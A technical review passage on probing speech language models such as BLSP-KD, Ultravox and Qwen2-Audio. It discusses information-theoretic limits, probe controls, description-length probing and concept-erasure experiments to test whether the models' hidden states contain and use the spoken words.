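In all three versions of BLSP-KD, the error rate was 0.1 or 0.2 points lower at layer 32 than at layer 0. The language model can't have added information about what the speaker said, so the later hidden states may be easier for a small probe to decode, or the differences may be noise. If each comparison were a coin toss, layer 32 would have the lower error rate in all three one time in eight.

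Words are plausibly easier to read from later layers because Qwen has learned a lot about English. After "She put the red", its hidden states encode which words are likely to come next, and a probe can use those predictions to choose between "cup" and "cub". This doesn't violate the inequality, because the best possible decoder for layer 0 would already incorporate as much information about English as Qwen does.

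The same argument applies to layers that were not probed. Wang and colleagues probed the version trained with both losses only at layers 0 and 32, but words that are recoverable at layer 32 must also be present at layers 8, 16 and 24, because all the information from the recording passes through them. Probes at those layers could show only whether the words are easier or harder to read there.

A probe can already recover about 96% of the words at layer 0, so the encoder and the adapter must have supplied that information. The scores at later layers show that the language model doesn't destroy it. Even if the layer-0 states determined every word perfectly, the 32 layers lost at most 0.85 bits per word on average, because that is the most uncertainty about the words that can remain after the last layer.

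We would therefore expect a flat profile if the adapter supplies the words and the language model leaves them mostly intact. A flat profile is not evidence that the language model performs speech recognition in its middle layers.

### Why the words survive 32 layers

The input KL loss trains the last layer to predict the next word, which doesn't require it to keep the current one. Its survival is nevertheless unsurprising, because of how transformers work. The equations in Irie and colleagues' paper show that each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and that each part adds its result to the vector it received. These additions are called residual connections. After 32 layers, the vector at a given position is

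$$\mathbf{h}^{(32)} = \mathbf{h}^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{32}\left(\mathbf{a}^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{f}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{(\ell)}$ and $\mathbf{f}^{(\ell)}$ are what the two parts of layer $\ell$ add. The original vector from the adapter is still in the sum. To erase a word, the layers would have to add something that cancels whatever distinguishes it from other words. This can happen, but it doesn't happen automatically.

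A hidden state is also large enough to hold both the current word and a prediction of the next one. In Qwen-7B, it has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision, and identifying one word out of 20,000 takes only 14.3 bits. The current word and the prediction can use different directions in this space.

Irie and colleagues found that their models needed residual connections to train stably. As a side effect, these connections would preserve the input to some extent even if the model had no use for the exact words.

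### Information for an unlimited reader and for a limited one

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power who knows all the relevant probabilities. Researchers disagree about whether probes should measure information in this sense.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that they should. Any probe that assigns probabilities to the possible answers gives a lower limit on the mutual information:

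$$I(W;\mathbf{h}) \ge H(W) - H_q(W \mid \mathbf{h})$$

Here $H_q$ is the probe's average loss in bits, which is lower when the probe gives the correct answers higher probability. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a more accurate estimate, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large it is. In this view, a probe can recover only what the hidden states determine, so there is no need to worry that a large one might "just learn the task."

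Wang and colleagues report only word error rates for BLSP-KD. Based on the formula, it would be better to report a probe's loss on the test recordings, which would put an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty directly, without Fano's worst-case assumption about errors.

Pimentel and colleagues then apply their argument to BERT, a text model. BERT almost certainly produces different vectors for different sentences, so its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language but nothing about BERT. In their experiments on 11 languages, BERT's vectors gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech than simple word vectors in only five. In several languages the estimate for BERT was lower. The true value cannot be lower, so even carefully tuned probes miss information that a perfect probe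 would extract. They conclude that research should focus on how easy the information is to extract, but they don't propose a measure. A follow-up, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), recommends judging probes against a randomised control.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do propose one. They first choose a family of readers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and define usable information as the amount by which the hidden states improve the predictions of the best reader in that family:

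$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{h} \to W) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(W) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(W \mid \mathbf{h})$$

The first term is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can achieve without the hidden states, and the second is the lowest with them. If the family includes every possible reader, the difference between the two terms is ordinary mutual information.

The main example is an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text. For an ordinary reader, it has almost no usable information until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore create usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply to it.

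The same thing can happen between two layers. Suppose again that two numbers, each 1 or −1, are equal for "cup" and unequal for "cub", and that all four combinations are equally likely. Together, the two numbers contain 1 bit of information about the word. The best a linear probe can do is give each word a probability of 50%, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the result is 1 for "cup" and −1 for "cub". The usable information then rises to 1 bit, while the total information stays at 1 bit.

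*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also notes that a representation can have a lot of total information but little usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear. Whisper's encoder appears to be an example, since a linear probe recovered only about a quarter of the characters from it, while Whisper's own decoder transcribes accurately.

Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, estimated how much phonetic information is linearly accessible in the encoders of two families of recognisers. The estimate was lower for the Whisper encoder in Voxtral than for the encoder in FireRedASR. They interpret this to mean that Voxtral leaves more of the uncertainty for its language model to resolve. Their measure ignores word order, because they averaged each recording over time and compared it with a count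 of its speech sounds. They describe it as a relative indicator only.

For BLSP-KD, mutual information measures whether the hidden states contain the words at all, and usable information measures whether a simple mechanism could extract them. The unknown size of the probe is a serious problem only for usable information. Neither measure establishes whether the language model itself uses the information, because a probe may find information that the model's later layers don't use.

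### Different texts always give different hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, in standard transformer language models, two different texts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last position. "Almost never" means that the probability of such a collision is zero if the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution and training takes a finite number of gradient steps of ordinary size. This result seems at first to make these measurements unnecessary.

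In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the hidden states of two texts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly small set of weights. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two texts different hidden states. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the small set, and the proof also shows that training doesn't move them into it.

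They also looked for collisions in real models and found none in about 5 billion comparisons between 100,000 texts. They then recovered texts exactly from the hidden states at one layer, one token at a time. Given the tokens recovered so far, their algorithm tries candidates for the next one until the model produces the observed hidden state. It recovered every token of 100 texts, some of which were random sequences of tokens, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small.

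For text input, then, the words are always in the hidden states, and Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a failed probe is never evidence of missing information. This conclusion doesn't carry over to speech, because the proof depends on a finite number of possible texts and speech vectors vary continuously. No continuous function can map several vectors of 4,096 numbers to a single one without sometimes giving the same output for different inputs, so collisions at the last position are unavoidable in principle. The hidden states at all positions together might still be unique, but Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that individual parts of a transformer can map different vectors to the same output. They leave models for other kinds of input, such as music and images, as an open problem. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise treats language models as invertible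 only for a restricted set of inputs. The recovery algorithm doesn't transfer to speech either, because there is no finite list of sounds to try.

Hidden states can also be unique but hard to tell apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two texts that Nikolaou and colleagues compared was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. A difference of 0.001 is enough for their algorithm, which can reproduce the hidden states almost exactly, but a small probe could easily fail to detect it.

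An extension of the theorem to speech would still cover only the language model, starting from layer 0, and the adapter could lose the words before that. Two recordings of "cup" by different speakers give different vectors, so the vectors can all be unique without identifying the word. If the adapter produced the same range of vectors for "cup" as for "cub", the language model could preserve every difference between recordings, but its hidden states still couldn't be used to distinguish the two words.

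## How much of the result could come from the probe or the speech encoder

An error rate of about 4% limits how much BLSP-KD's hidden states can have lost, but it doesn't show where the words the probe recovered came from. The probe may have learned speech recognition from its own training transcripts, or guessed unclear words from their neighbours. Whisper's encoder may have done nearly all of the recognition before the adapter received anything. The test recordings were audiobooks, like part of the adapter's training data, and the error rate may be much higher on other kinds of speech.

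### Encoders that learned from sound alone

The most useful comparison is in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, where Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues probed nine speech encoders trained on recordings without transcripts. Data2Vec, for example, receives a partly masked recording and learns to predict the vectors it would compute from the unmasked one. HuBERT learns to predict cluster labels made by grouping similar vectors.

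Zaiem and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a probe on top of it with the CTC loss, using 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. The probe was a two-layer recurrent network with the same design as the one in *SUPERB*. Its input was a weighted average of all the encoder's layers, and the weights were learned along with the probe. The table gives its WER on test-clean, with and without a separate language model of the kind used in *SUPERB*. The last column is for Buckeye, a collection of spontaneous English conversations, where the probe had only 9.5 hours of training data.

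| Encoder | Audiobooks | Audiobooks, with language model | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data2Vec Large | 3.10 | 2.58 | 22.63 |
| WavLM Large | 3.48 | 2.87 | 27.31 |
| HuBERT Large | 3.57 | 2.90 | 51.30 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 3.72 | 3.13 | 20.72 |
| Data2Vec Base | 5.30 | 4.03 | 37.26 |
| WavLM Base+ | 5.96 | 4.84 | 42.21 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 6.23 | 4.86 | 24.87 |
| HuBERT Base | 6.24 | 5.03 | 45.53 |
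| DistilHuBERT | 13.99 | 9.96 | 35.59 |

Probes on four of the speech encoders alone, without the language model, reach a lower error rate on audiobooks than BLSP-KD's best, 4.2%. A probe can therefore score this well on a model that contains no language model and has no previous link to text. BLSP-KD's score shows that the words are recoverable, but it is not evidence that the model represents speech in a text-like way.

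BLSP-KD's task is harder in one respect, because its adapter has to fit the evidence about a word into roughly one vector per token. The nine encoders produce 50 vectors per second, so the probe can combine evidence about a word from many vectors.

### Could the probe have learned recognition by itself?

To find out how much of the recognition the probes did themselves, Zaiem and colleagues also trained them on plain spectrograms. These record only how much energy the sound has in each frequency band, so any recognition has to happen in the probe. The recurrent probe had an error rate of 22.56% on spectrograms, compared with an average of about 5.8% on the nine encoders.

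A Conformer probe, which combines attention with convolution, did much better on the same spectrograms. It had an error rate of 8.91% with 16 layers but only 11 million parameters. ContextNet, a purely convolutional network, had an error rate of 43.12% with about 32 million parameters. The number of parameters poorly predicts how much recognition a probe can learn, so knowing the width of BLSP-KD's probe would only partly show how much it could have learned.

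With the Conformer, DistilHuBERT scored 14.97%, worse than the spectrograms. (According to the paper's text, every encoder beat the spectrograms on this task, but its results contradict this.) A frozen encoder can make words harder to recover than they were in the sound, so one would want to rule this out for BLSP-KD's adapter.

BLSP-KD's probe never receives the sound, so it can learn to recognize speech only from differences the adapter has kept. For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues argue that learning a task and reading the answer from the hidden states are a false dichotomy.

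### Guessing from neighbouring words

The separate language model removed between 16% and 29% of the errors on audiobooks. Zeineldeen and colleagues measured a 22% reduction, which is within that range and would be enough to explain the probe's lead over the comparable recogniser.

The language model cut WavLM Large's error rate on conversations from 27.31% to 14.27%, so a probe could seem to recover many words from difficult recordings while relying heavily on context.

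Recordings of words read aloud in random order would directly test whether the probe uses context to guess words. In "down red she the cup put", the neighbouring words don't help identify "cup". A probe trained on ordinary sentences might even do worse here than one that hadn't learned word sequences, because it would favour the usual word order. Comparing the probe's errors on shuffled and ordinary sentences from the same speakers would show roughly how much it relies on context.

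### LibriSpeech is an unusual test

In experiments by Zaiem and colleagues, the ranking of the encoders usually depended on the probe, but it hardly did on LibriSpeech. There, the rankings with the recurrent probe and the Conformer had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order. When the researchers changed the probe on other recordings, the correlation was only 0.56 for English conversations, 0.62 for Welsh and 0.15 for Basque.

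WavLM Large, for example, came fourth on conversations with the recurrent probe and first with ContextNet, which lowered its error rate from 27.31% to 15.61%. HuBERT Large came third on audiobooks but last on conversations. Its error rate there, 51.30%, was barely better than the 54.17% that the same kind of probe achieved with spectrograms.

Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the encoders are biased towards LibriSpeech, because developers regularly include it in the training audio. Some of the drop on conversations must also come from the smaller amount of probe training data.

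All of BLSP-KD's probe scores come from LibriSpeech, which also supplied part of the adapter's training data, but Wang and colleagues tested translation on MuST-C, a collection of talks not used in training. There, BLSP-KD scored 0.7 BLEU above the cascade with the comparable recogniser, down from 1.1 above it on recordings like those in its training data. It scored 3.0 BLEU below the cascade with the full Whisper recogniser, compared with 2.3 below it on the familiar recordings. These changes between tests are small, and the two tests cover different sets of languages, but they fit the idea that BLSP-KD preserves words less well in unfamiliar speech.

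### Why a probe on Garhwali speech failed

Batra, Singh and colleagues, in *Seeds Before Objectives*, got a very different result from an encoder trained without transcripts. They used 8.8 hours of Garhwali field recordings to train a linear CTC probe on the hidden states of w2v-BERT 2.0, a multilingual encoder with 24 layers. The word error rate was 85.8% at the best layer, the 16th, and 99.5% at the last.

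The recordings can't have been missing most of the words. Batra and colleagues trained the whole encoder to transcribe Garhwali on 8.8 hours of speech, and it reached an error rate of about 47% using the same sound. That rate is still high, which shows how difficult the recordings are.

The experiments on Welsh and Basque help explain the contrast with LibriSpeech. Zaiem and colleagues had 11 hours of training data for Welsh and 15.8 hours for Basque. With the recurrent probe, the average error rate was 5.8% on English audiobooks, 50.6% on Welsh and 44.7% on Basque. The encoders and probe design were the same, so the difference of 39 to 45 points comes from the language, the recordings and the amount of training data. When they replaced the recurrent network with a small one that processes each position separately, the averages rose by about another 25 points, to 74.5% for Welsh and 69.5%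 for Basque, which is close to the Garhwali result.

In the Garhwali model fully trained for recognition, a new linear probe at the last layer had an error rate of 46.6%, practically the same as the model's own. This training lowered the probe's error rate by only 9 points at layer 4 but by 53 points at layer 24, so most of the rearranging into a linearly readable form happened in the upper layers.

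Research on handwriting recognition shows that two probes can have very different error rates on the same vectors. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, trained a linear and a recurrent CTC probe on frozen image encoders. With the MAE encoder, the recurrent probe got 5.5% of characters wrong on average, and the linear probe's error rate was 5.7 percentage points higher. With MoCo-v3, the recurrent probe got 19.2% wrong, and the linear probe's error rate was 59.1 points higher.

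They interpret the gap between the two probes' error rates as the part of the transcription that the recurrent network reconstructs. That network can only combine evidence already spread across positions, so a large gap means the text is present but scattered. On medieval German manuscripts, MoCo-v3 gave 5.8% errors with the recurrent probe and 52.0% with the linear one. A recurrent probe can thus reach an error rate near BLSP-KD's even when little of the text can be read from each vector on its own. A linear probe at layers 0 and 32 of BLSP-KD would show whether this is true of its vectors.

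### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to detect probes that can learn a task from almost any representation. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a text model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels, so "cup" might always count as a preposition and "the" as a plural noun. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise each word's label.

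Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is little evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, the most common way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity.

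The same procedure needs a different interpretation for transcripts. Suppose every transcript replaces "cup" with "river" and "red" with "seven". A probe that writes "She put the seven river down" must have first identified "red" and "cup". Hewitt and Liang point out that their control task also requires the probe to identify the word each vector stands for. This is incidental when the probe predicts parts of speech, but it is what a transcript experiment is trying to measure, so a high score on the random labels would be good evidence that the hidden states contain the words.

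*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a standard baseline. According to the review, low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe relied on spurious features. For transcripts, low selectivity could mean that the probe recognises words well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with parts of speech. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, but another test suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

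Swapped words could still show how the hidden states represent the real words. If each vector clearly identifies a whole word, the probe only has to learn a list of substitutions, and a few examples of each should be enough. If the vectors mostly describe sounds, the probe can use regular spelling to write real words, but it will need many more examples to write swapped words because their spelling doesn't match the sounds. The comparison should include only words that are common in the probe's training data, because the probe can't learn the substitute for a word that never appears there.

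A control for guessing would have to break the link with the recording while keeping the context useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does something like this for another kind of probe. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Hidden states from early positions work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

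For speech, the words would have to be shuffled among similar contexts. After "She put the red", one recording might continue with "cup", another with "dress" and a third with "pen". Exchanging these words among the transcripts keeps the sentences plausible, but the words no longer match the sound. A probe that relied only on context would do equally well with the exchanged words and the real ones, so the difference between a probe's two scores would measure what the hidden states add.

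### The effort behind a score

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a probe has to work as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine two people who both have the hidden states, while only one of them has the labels and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small first block without any help. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total length is

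$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j \in \text{block } b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid \mathbf{h}_j)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $B$ is the number of blocks. For each label $y_j$ in block $b$, $q_{b-1}$ is the probability that the probe gives it after training on all the earlier blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

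On the first layer of ELMo, their probe was 97.5% accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on random ones. The code lengths were much further apart, at 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. On ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code length was still longer, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones.

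The same calculation would work for transcripts. Assume that the probe chooses among Qwen's 152,000 tokens, so each token takes 17.2 bits to send without a trained probe, and that there are 100,000 tokens to send. The first 1,000 take 17,200 bits either way. If the words are easy to read, the next 9,000 might take 2 bits each with a probe trained on the first 1,000, and the remaining 90,000 might take 0.5 bits each with a better-trained probe, for a total of about 80,000 bits. If the words are hard to read, those tokens might take 10 bits and 3 bits each, for a total of about 377,000. In both cases, the probe could still have a 4% error rate after training on all 100,000 tokens.

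A simpler version would report the probe's WER after training on one, ten and a hundred hours of data. If BLSP-KD's probe reached 5% WER after one hour, it could hardly have learned much speech recognition by itself.

### Untrained networks

Replacing the trained network with a random one shows how much a probe can achieve without that training. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, nearly as high as the 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Voita and Titov randomised all of ELMo's layers above the word vectors. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code length differed more clearly, rising from 192 to 294 kilobits.

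Probes do so well on random layers because these layers scramble their input without necessarily destroying the information in it. A probe could probably also recover many words from the output of an untrained adapter on top of Whisper. If it recovered 95% of them, that would suggest the KL losses contribute little to preserving the words.

BLSP-KD's adapter complicates this experiment because training also determines how many vectors it produces. In an untrained adapter, the weights in the integrate-and-fire step would be around 0.5, so 50 incoming vectors per second would become about 25. The speakers in test-clean say about 2.7 words per second, so the probe would have roughly nine vectors for each word, which would make its task much easier. The adapter could be forced to produce the correct number of tokens, as it is during training, but it would then cut the recording into nearly equal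 slices that ignore word boundaries. Running both versions would help separate the benefit of finding the boundaries from the benefit of training the transformer layers.

### The experiments missing for BLSP-KD

Wang and colleagues report no control of this kind for their probes. The table lists five controls that would narrow the explanation, with the closest evidence from other experiments.

| Experiment | If the error rate stays near 4% | If it is much higher | Closest evidence so far |
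|---|---|---|---|
| Same probe on Whisper's raw output | The encoder already supplied words in readable form | The adapter made the words easier to read | Whisper's own decoder makes 2.8% errors |
| Same probe on an untrained adapter | Training was not needed to preserve the words | Training preserved them or made them readable | Untrained text models lose little accuracy on parts of speech |
| New adapter on an encoder without recognition training | The KL losses work without a recogniser's encoder | The result depends on Whisper | Recurrent probes on such encoders make 3.1% to 14.0% errors |
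| Nonsense words and rare names | The hidden states keep detail about unfamiliar words | The adapter or the probe depends on familiar words | SpeechMapper has trouble with names missing from its training data |
| Conversations and other new kinds of speech | The result holds beyond audiobooks | Words get lost in less familiar speech | Recurrent probes on other encoders make 20.7% to 51.3% errors |

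The experiment with Whisper's raw output is the most important one, because the adapter has no other source of information about the recording. It also fits a method that Pimentel and colleagues propose under the name "control functions". They compare a representation with a processed version of itself, and calculate how much information the processing removed. Here the adapter is the processing. With $W$ for the words, $\mathbf{e}$ for Whisper's output and $\mathbf{h}^{(0)}$ for the adapter's, the loss is

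$$I(W;\mathbf{e}) - I(W;\mathbf{h}^{(0)}) = H(W \mid \mathbf{h}^{(0)}) - H(W \mid \mathbf{e}) \ge 0$$

To estimate how much information about the words the adapter discards, we can train one probe on the encoder's output and another on the adapter's, then subtract the first probe's average loss in bits from the second's. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate can be if the words are easier to decode from the adapter's output. A negative estimate would mean that the adapter had done some of the recognition itself. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) compares encoder and adapter outputs in other spoken language models, and describes the adapter's output as strictly neither a speech encoder's representation nor a language model's.

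Whisper's output has many more vectors than the adapter's, so a fair comparison would need a probe that can handle both, such as an autoregressive one. A probe that outputs one token per vector could not be used for both.

Replacing Whisper would take more work because the adapter would have to be retrained on 1.9 million recordings. HuBERT Large or WavLM Large would be good choices, because the words in audiobooks are known to be recoverable from them. If BLSP-KD's method then failed, the encoder alone could not explain the failure. SALAD, the model from *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, already does not use Whisper. Its encoder and adapter both work strictly from left to right, so a probe could also measure how soon after a word is spoken it becomes readable. Sternberg and colleagues' probes of interleaved models are close to this experiment, but the results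 are top-ten scores rather than a transcript.

Rare names need a separate test because they hardly affect an average. If one word in fifty is a rare name, losing all of them would add only two points to a model's WER. One could test a sentence such as "She put the red dax down", where "dax" is a made-up word with no meaning to guess. If the probe outputs "ducks", the adapter may have replaced the unfamiliar sound with a familiar word, or the probe may be biased toward words in its training transcripts. If a probe of the same design gets "dax" right when run on Whisper's output, the word was more likely lost in the adapter.

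The raw-output test, the untrained adapter and the learning curve need new probes but no new speech language model, and the tests with names and conversations need only new recordings.

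## Whether the model uses the words that a probe can read

A probe can recover about 96% of the words in clean audiobooks from BLSP-KD's hidden states. Those words could still account for little of the variation in the hidden states, and the model's answers might not depend on them. If an answer depends on "cup", removing the difference between "cup" and "cub" from the hidden states should change the answer.

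The best probe score comes from hidden states that the model hardly uses. Wang and colleagues got their 4.2% error rate at layer 32, the last layer. When the model writes an answer, attention in each layer draws on what the layer below computed at earlier positions. No layer comes after the 32nd, so its hidden states for the spoken words don't affect the answer, except perhaps the last one, which the output layer may use to predict the answer's first word. Any spoken words that affect the answer must therefore reach it from lower layers.

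### Removing a property to see what changes

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a test of whether a model depends on a property that a probe can read. They train a linear probe to predict the property, then remove the directions it used from the hidden states. For example, if the probe distinguished "cup" from "cub" by one number in the hidden state, that number becomes zero for both words. Other directions may still reveal the property, so they train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too, repeating until no linear probe does clearly better than always guessing the most common label. The model then continues from the altered hidden states.

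Removing any directions can lower accuracy, so one control removes the same number of random directions. Another control gives the model the correct label as an extra input and retrains the part that follows. If accuracy recovers, losing that property can explain the drop.

Without any removal, BERT, a text model, correctly predicted 94% of the words that it could also see in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
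|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could find the start and end of phrases fairly well, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after Elazar and colleagues removed that information from its last layer. This only shows that BERT doesn't need phrase boundaries at that layer. When they hid the words from BERT and removed the boundaries from a middle layer instead, its predictions got somewhat worse.

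The method is hard to apply to exact words. Each round removes about as many directions as there are labels, and BERT's hidden states have only 768 directions. For grammatical relations, the method removed 738 of them, and removing that many random directions was nearly as destructive. Qwen-7B's hidden states have 4,096 directions, so with 10,000 words as labels, a single round could remove everything. An experimenter has to use simpler labels in place of the exact words.

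Later layers can also rebuild information removed from an earlier one, because the method removes only the part that a linear probe can read. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points.

### Erasing text from Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio

Nobody has published a removal experiment on BLSP-KD, but Billa did one on Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Billa used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which calculates the directions to remove in one step instead of training a series of probes. Billa erased the information at nine layers at once, from layer 0 to layer 31, to stop the models from rebuilding it.

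Three of the erasures targeted text. The first removed the information that predicts which of 159 labels a recording's first word has. The second removed the information the CTC probe used to predict characters, and the third removed the information that predicts how often each character occurs. As controls, Billa erased either pitch and loudness or 159 random directions. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 spoken questions per task.

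| Erased | Directions | Ultravox, news topic | Ultravox, sentiment | Ultravox, common sense | Qwen2-Audio, news topic | Qwen2-Audio, sentiment | Qwen2-Audio, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 63.6 |
| First-word label | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Characters in order (CTC) | 49 | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
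| Character frequencies | 48 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 6.5 |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 75.1 | 79.1 | 57.1 |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 51.0 |
| Random guessing | – | 25 | 50 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 20 |

Billa concludes that both models need their text representations to do these tasks. The random control partly supports this, since removing 159 random directions did far less harm than removing the 159 that predict the first word.

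But the loss of the speaker's words cannot alone explain the scores near 0%. A model that had lost the words but could still answer would get about half of the sentiment questions right by guessing. Scores near 0% suggest that the models wrote few or no usable answers.

This probably happened because the erasure continued while the models were writing. To write "sports" or "positive", a model needs hidden states that represent text, and the erasure removed text-related directions from those too. It may also have damaged the hidden states for the typed instruction and the list of possible answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model lost the spoken words or could no longer read or write.

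Billa's change to LEACE may have made the damage worse. LEACE normally sets the erased directions to their average value, but Billa turned this off because the average came from audio positions and made the models collapse when they wrote text. The erased part instead becomes zero, which may also be far from the values that the later layers normally receive.

Erasing random directions is probably too mild a control for this kind of damage. In Ultravox, erasing the two directions for pitch and loudness lowered accuracy on all three tasks more than erasing 159 random directions did, although the answers don't depend on pitch or loudness. Erasing the pitch and loudness directions also made the text harder to decode in Qwen2-Audio, but hardly did in Ultravox.

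A better experiment would erase the directions only at the audio positions, not in the instruction or the answer. Running the same erasure on typed questions with no audio would also help. If accuracy still fell to zero, the loss of spoken words couldn't be the cause.

### Giving Ultravox's decoded text to a second model

In another experiment, Billa applied the logit lens to Ultravox's audio positions at layer 31 and gave the decoded text to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the language model inside Ultravox. Only about a third of the decoded tokens appeared in the correct transcript. If the copy still gave the same answers as Ultravox, the decoded text would be enough to explain Ultravox's answers.

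Cohen's kappa measures how often two systems agree beyond what chance would produce. With $p_o$ for the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ for the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two systems each answer "positive" half the time, they agree on 50% of the questions by chance. Agreement on 57% then gives a kappa of 0.14, and agreement on every question gives 1.

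| Task | Kappa, decoded text and Ultravox | Kappa, Whisper cascade and Ultravox | Accuracy, decoded text | Accuracy, Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.943 | 0.933 | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Sentiment | 0.141 | 0.737 | 51.3 | 84.2 |
| Common sense | 0.253 | 0.800 | 33.1 | 66.9 |
| Emotion | 0.154 | 0.556 | 22.4 | 42.1 |

A few keywords such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a news topic. Sentiment often depends on a small word like "not", and the copy of Llama did little better than chance when it judged sentiment from the decoded text. Ultravox got 84.2% right on sentiment, so it must have used information that the logit lens missed.

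The high agreement on news doesn't show that Ultravox used the decoded text either. Its answers could agree with that text because both come from the same audio. Layer 31 is also so close to the end of the model that hardly any attention layers remain to carry the text from there to the answer.

Ultravox's mistakes are better evidence that it depends on the words. Billa compared them with the mistakes of a cascade in which Whisper wrote a transcript for the same Llama model. When both systems got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the common-sense questions, the figure was 85%. In one of these questions, Whisper transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the clue that the question was about Canada. Both systems answered New York instead of Toronto.

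So Ultravox often behaves as if it were working from a transcript. But many of the shared mistakes come from the shared language model, since Whisper's transcript was correct in 81% of the shared errors on news.

### How much of a hidden state the words explain

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the usual probe. They predicted a speech model's hidden states from a description of the recording, which included its acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and words. The score is the share of the variation that a linear prediction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ fails to explain:

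$$\text{UV} = \frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average hidden state. They then left out one part of the description at a time. If the unexplained share rises a lot without the speech sounds, the speech sounds account for something that the rest of the description can't.

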